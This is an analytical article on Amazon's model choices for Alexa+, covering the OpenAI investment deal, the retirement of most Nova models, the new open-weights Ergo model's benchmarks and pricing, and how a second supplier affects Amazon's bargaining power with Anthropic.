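The first reports of the talks mentioned Alexa. In the week of the national launch, The Information wrote that OpenAI might have to assign its own researchers and engineers to build customised models for Amazon's products. It cited two unnamed sources, one involved in the talks. Only one mentioned Alexa, as a product that could use such models, and added that the companies might have to adjust the models to answer customers the way Amazon wants. That would matter for Alexa+, because Amazon tunes each model to sound like Alexa.

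Under the final agreement, Amazon would invest $15 billion in OpenAI first and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI would spend $100 billion on AWS over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion agreement, and use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The new spending averages $12.5 billion a year, more than the $11 billion a year implied by the $110 billion minimum in Anthropic's ten-year contract.

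OpenAI and Amazon would develop customised models that Amazon's developers could use in "customer-facing applications", which could include Alexa+. No Amazon team would have to use them. Amazon's announcement names Alexa only in the standard list of company achievements at the end. The version published by OpenAI (2026) lacks that list and doesn't mention Alexa.

Both versions say the new models will complement Nova, and neither mentions Anthropic. If Claude handles the hardest requests, a strong OpenAI model would be more likely to replace Claude than to replace a small Nova model. But a joint announcement with OpenAI was unlikely to discuss OpenAI's main rival, so the omission isn't evidence of a plan to drop Claude.

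Amazon declined to say which applications would come first, telling reporters this was "still TBD", according to Axios' *Amazon's OpenAI deal could reshape how you shop*. The retail analysts Axios interviewed focused on Amazon's store. Neil Saunders of GlobalData called the deal "mostly an AWS story" and expected any customised models to help people find and compare products. Sucharita Kodali of Forrester doubted there was a clear benefit for consumers and suggested that ChatGPT might replace Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, or that the companies might combine the two. Amazon could therefore use an OpenAI model in its store without using one to answer requests to an Echo.

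### Has Alexa+ used an OpenAI model?

The Alexa team can now use OpenAI's models through Amazon Bedrock, as it can Nova and Claude. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products in April, and that Amazon said the next day it would offer them to its own customers. GPT-6 Astra became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Daniel Rausch had said in 2025 that Alexa+ would evolve with the best models on Bedrock, which now include OpenAI's.

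There is no public sign that the team has taken up the option. When Amazon revised its launch page for Alexa+ on 1 September, the page still named only Nova and Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the team hasn't used another model, because the revision was meant to clarify prices and GPT-6 Astra reached Bedrock a week later. Amazon could also be testing a customised model with employees, or using one for a small share of requests. Customers probably wouldn't notice, because the model would have to sound like Alexa.

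AWS describes GPT-6 Astra as suited to demanding business workflows and operating computers and web browsers. In Alexa+, it would make more sense for booking a repair on an unfamiliar website than for turning on a lamp. The customised models could be smaller and faster, but neither company has described them.

When the talks became public, Goldman asked whether OpenAI could solve Alexa's long-standing problems. OpenAI could probably solve only some of them. A better model might plan a trip more sensibly or make fewer false claims about what it has done, but it would still lack information about what a household has plugged into a power strip.

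### The shrinking Nova line

In December 2025, Amazon called its new Nova 2 models "frontier", the industry's word for the most capable models, in a press release. Six months later, Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of them, told CNBC that Amazon's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the biggest and hardest jobs (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). He hoped Amazon would be "in the conversation about leading models in the coming year".

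DeSantis had taken over Amazon's foundation models only in December 2025, so he was mostly judging work done under someone else, which may have made it easier to be frank. His admission covers only the most demanding work, and a model far behind Claude at writing software can still be good enough for simple tasks such as setting a timer.

In July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had put four models (Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas) into "keep the lights on" mode. Employees used the phrase for models that Amazon still supports for existing customers but no longer prioritizes, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*. A spokesperson replied that AI models remained one of Amazon's most important projects, The Decoder reported in *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*.

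Amazon had gone further than maintenance for three of the four. According to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), AWS's public schedule gave Premier, Canvas and Reel end-of-life dates in September, so this part of the story doesn't depend on unnamed sources. The table combines eWeek's account with the line-up Amazon published on 22 October.

| Nova model | What it produces | Status |
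|---|---|---|
| Premier | Text | End of life scheduled for 14 September 2026 |
| Canvas | Images | End of life scheduled for 30 September 2026 |
| Reel | Video | End of life scheduled for 30 September 2026 |
| 2 Omni | Text and images | Reportedly in maintenance, no end date in July |
| Micro | Text | In the October line-up |
| Pro | Text | In the October line-up |
| 2 Lite | Text | In the October line-up, reportedly still in development |
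| 2.5 Sonic | Speech | In the October line-up, successor to 2 Sonic |

Business Insider also reported that Amazon was continuing with two services, Nova Forge for customised models and Nova Act for agents that use web browsers. Nova Act, which runs on a version of Nova 2 Lite, could suit the bookings that Alexa+ is supposed to make on websites without an API. Amazon advertises reliability of more than 90%, so up to one booking in ten could still fail.

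### Why the retired models may matter little

A voice assistant has little use for most of what Amazon retired. Reel generates videos and Canvas generates pictures, which don't help with tasks like finding a song or locking a door. AWS released Omni in preview only two months before Alexa+ opened nationally, and at first offered it only to Forge customers, so Alexa+ probably didn't rely on it.

The remaining models are closer to what Alexa+ needs. Micro and Lite are fast and cheap, and Sonic, the speech model, can handle interruptions. Amazon says Sonic 2.5 responds faster than version 2 and is significantly more accurate at calling tools, which in Alexa+ would mean choosing the right API and filling in its parameters. The update suggests that Amazon kept working on voice while it gave up on images and video. Whether Alexa+ uses Sonic is unknown.

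Premier is the exception, because a large text model could have taken over some of Claude's harder requests. Amazon could also have distilled smaller models from it. Amazon now recommends Nova Pro for that, and some of its engineers reportedly use Claude, so losing Premier as a teacher model may not matter much.

Losing it as a candidate for hard requests is more serious. In October, Amazon called Nova Pro its most capable multimodal model, meaning one that handles images and video as well as text. The name has no "2", unlike Nova 2 Lite, and the line-up doesn't include the Nova 2 Pro preview from December 2025, so Amazon's best general-purpose Nova model seems to be the Nova Pro it released in December 2024. That model trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 11 of 20 benchmarks at the time.

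Amazon has also cut jobs in its AI organisation, including roles in model customisation and post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. Making a general model good at Alexa's requests requires this kind of work. The Alexa team has its own engineers, so the effect on Alexa+ is hard to judge.

### Ergo, the new model

Business Insider's sources had said Amazon would show a new flagship model at re:Invent and might keep the Nova name. Amazon released the model there on 1 December but called it Ergo. It came from Frontier Model Research, a group led by Pieter Abbeel, who joined Amazon in 2024 through its deal with the robotics company Covariant. *Amazon launches Ergo* (Paul, 2026) reports that the group built its training infrastructure from scratch in 11 months.

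Ergo is an open-weights model, so anyone can download its parameters, train it further and run it on their own computers. This makes little difference to the Alexa team, which could presumably do the same with a closed Amazon model.

Amazon published Ergo's scores on 12 benchmarks beside those of its competitors. Five of them show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
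|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, coding) | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, professional work) | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 45.6 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, coding) | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 9.0 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own, long tasks) | 20.5 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 5.7 |

Across all 12 tests, Ergo beat Opus 5.5 on 2 and GPT-6 Astra on 3. It beat Opus 4.8, the previous Opus version in Amazon's comparison, on 11. Ergo is therefore roughly one generation behind the best closed models, with the largest gaps on long and scientific tasks. Amazon kept the data for its own tests out of Ergo's training and considers those tests the most objective measure, so it deserves some credit for publishing results in which Opus 5.5 leads by 17 to 40 points.

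Among open models, Ergo's main competitor is Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Ergo did better on all three of Amazon's internal tests, while Kimi did better on most of the public ones. Paul wrote that Ergo had the best score of any open model on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but five open models scored higher in Amazon's own table.

In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, Herrera (2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester as saying that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought that Amazon had chosen to compete on cost and efficiency.

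None of the 12 benchmarks tests a home assistant, and Ergo had been available for only four days by 5 December. Before Alexa+ can adopt Ergo, Amazon will have to rewrite the prompts and test all the steps together.

Price is another reason to doubt that Ergo will handle everyday requests. Alexa+ reads long prompts and gives short answers, so the input price matters most. At list prices, a 5,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer would cost about 0.52 cents on Ergo, 0.53 cents on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.16 cents on Nova 2 Lite. Ergo's low output price, which Amazon advertises, hardly affects the total. Moving a simple request from Nova 2 Lite to Ergo would triple its cost, but moving a hard one from Claude Sonnet 5 to Ergo would halve it.

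### DeSantis's plan for cheaper models

DeSantis runs both chip design and model development at Amazon, and his plan for catching up depends on the two groups working together. At a conference in Paris in June, he argued that model designers need to know early what a new chip will be able to do. Otherwise, they can't start adapting their models until the chip is available, and they lose months. He said that collaboration leads to "better models, better chips, lower cost, and better efficiency," according to Amazon's account of the talk.

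Ergo follows this plan only in part. Amazon did the first and largest stage of Ergo's training on GPU clusters and some of the later training on its own Trainium chips. But Ergo runs on Trainium3 in Bedrock, and for Alexa+ the cost of running a model matters more than the cost of training it.

The chips could also give Alexa+ time for written-out reasoning, which Luu Tran's team avoided because it was too slow. Millward reports that Amazon is previewing a "Turbo" version of Ergo that produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with more than 400 for the standard version. Turbo could write 400 tokens of reasoning in less than a fifth of a second, a delay few people would notice, while Nova Micro would take nearly two seconds. Amazon has not yet set a price for Turbo, so this reasoning might be fast enough but still too expensive.

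DeSantis wants much faster responses. He said that human interaction runs on "a 40-millisecond clock", and that AI needs to react just as quickly to movements and stammering. In 40 milliseconds, Turbo could produce 88 tokens, enough for a sentence or two. However, it would have to read the prompt first, and Alexa+ would still have to carry out the action. DeSantis expects that such fast reactions will require new types of model.

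The new chip may speed up other companies' models as well as Amazon's own. In his re:Invent keynote, DeSantis promised to adapt models built "by Amazon or by our partners" to it. If these include Claude, Alexa+ could keep using Claude and answer hard requests faster.

### More bargaining power or more dependence

These changes may have strengthened Amazon's position with Anthropic. In 2025, Claude was the only outside model that Amazon named as part of Alexa+. Now Amazon can also use GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, and may have OpenAI's help to customise a model. It also has Ergo and can run open models from other companies. AWS insists publicly that it won't choose between its two big partners. Its executive Ruba Borno told Haranas that "there isn't one model to rule them all".

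The timing also fits, since Amazon was negotiating with OpenAI about two months before it signed the April agreement with Anthropic. Siegler, a commentator, speculated at the time that the talks might have been related to Anthropic's growing closeness to Microsoft. The price Amazon pays for Claude isn't public, so nobody outside the companies can tell whether the OpenAI deal got Amazon better terms.

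A second supplier helps Amazon less when switching is expensive. Suppose Claude costs 1 cent per hard request, an equally good OpenAI model costs 0.85 cents, and Alexa+ handles a billion such requests a year. Switching would save $1.5 million a year. If rewriting the prompts and testing the new model cost $5 million, Amazon would need more than three years to recover it, so Anthropic would have little reason to lower its price. But if Anthropic doubled its price to 2 cents, switching would save $11.5 million a year and pay for itself in about five months.

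These numbers are invented, but they show that an alternative may be more useful for preventing a large price increase than for getting a discount. The customised models could make Amazon's threat to switch more credible, because OpenAI's engineers would do some of the work. Amazon could benefit even if Alexa+ never used an OpenAI model.

The other reading is that Amazon has become more dependent on outside companies because its own models are weaker. DeSantis admitted that Nova had fallen short on the hardest work, and Amazon then retired Nova Premier without a direct successor. In tests of Moonraker, the multi-step version of Alexa that Bonggolto describes, engineers relied on one of Anthropic's models. Using an OpenAI model would reduce Amazon's dependence on Anthropic, but Amazon wouldn't control that model either.

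This reading is less convincing for simple requests. Internal documents described by TechNews show that Amazon was shifting work from Claude to its own models around the start of 2026, before it reportedly retired most of the flagship line. The models it retired were mostly unsuited to that work, and it kept its small models.

Amazon probably still needs an outside model for many hard requests, but it has more outside models to choose from than it did in 2025. Of Amazon's own models, Ergo is the most likely to reduce that need. Moonraker would be a natural place to try it, since Amazon designed Ergo for tasks with many steps. But Ergo would lose its price advantage over Claude if it often made mistakes, such as booking the wrong ride, and Claude had to redo the task.
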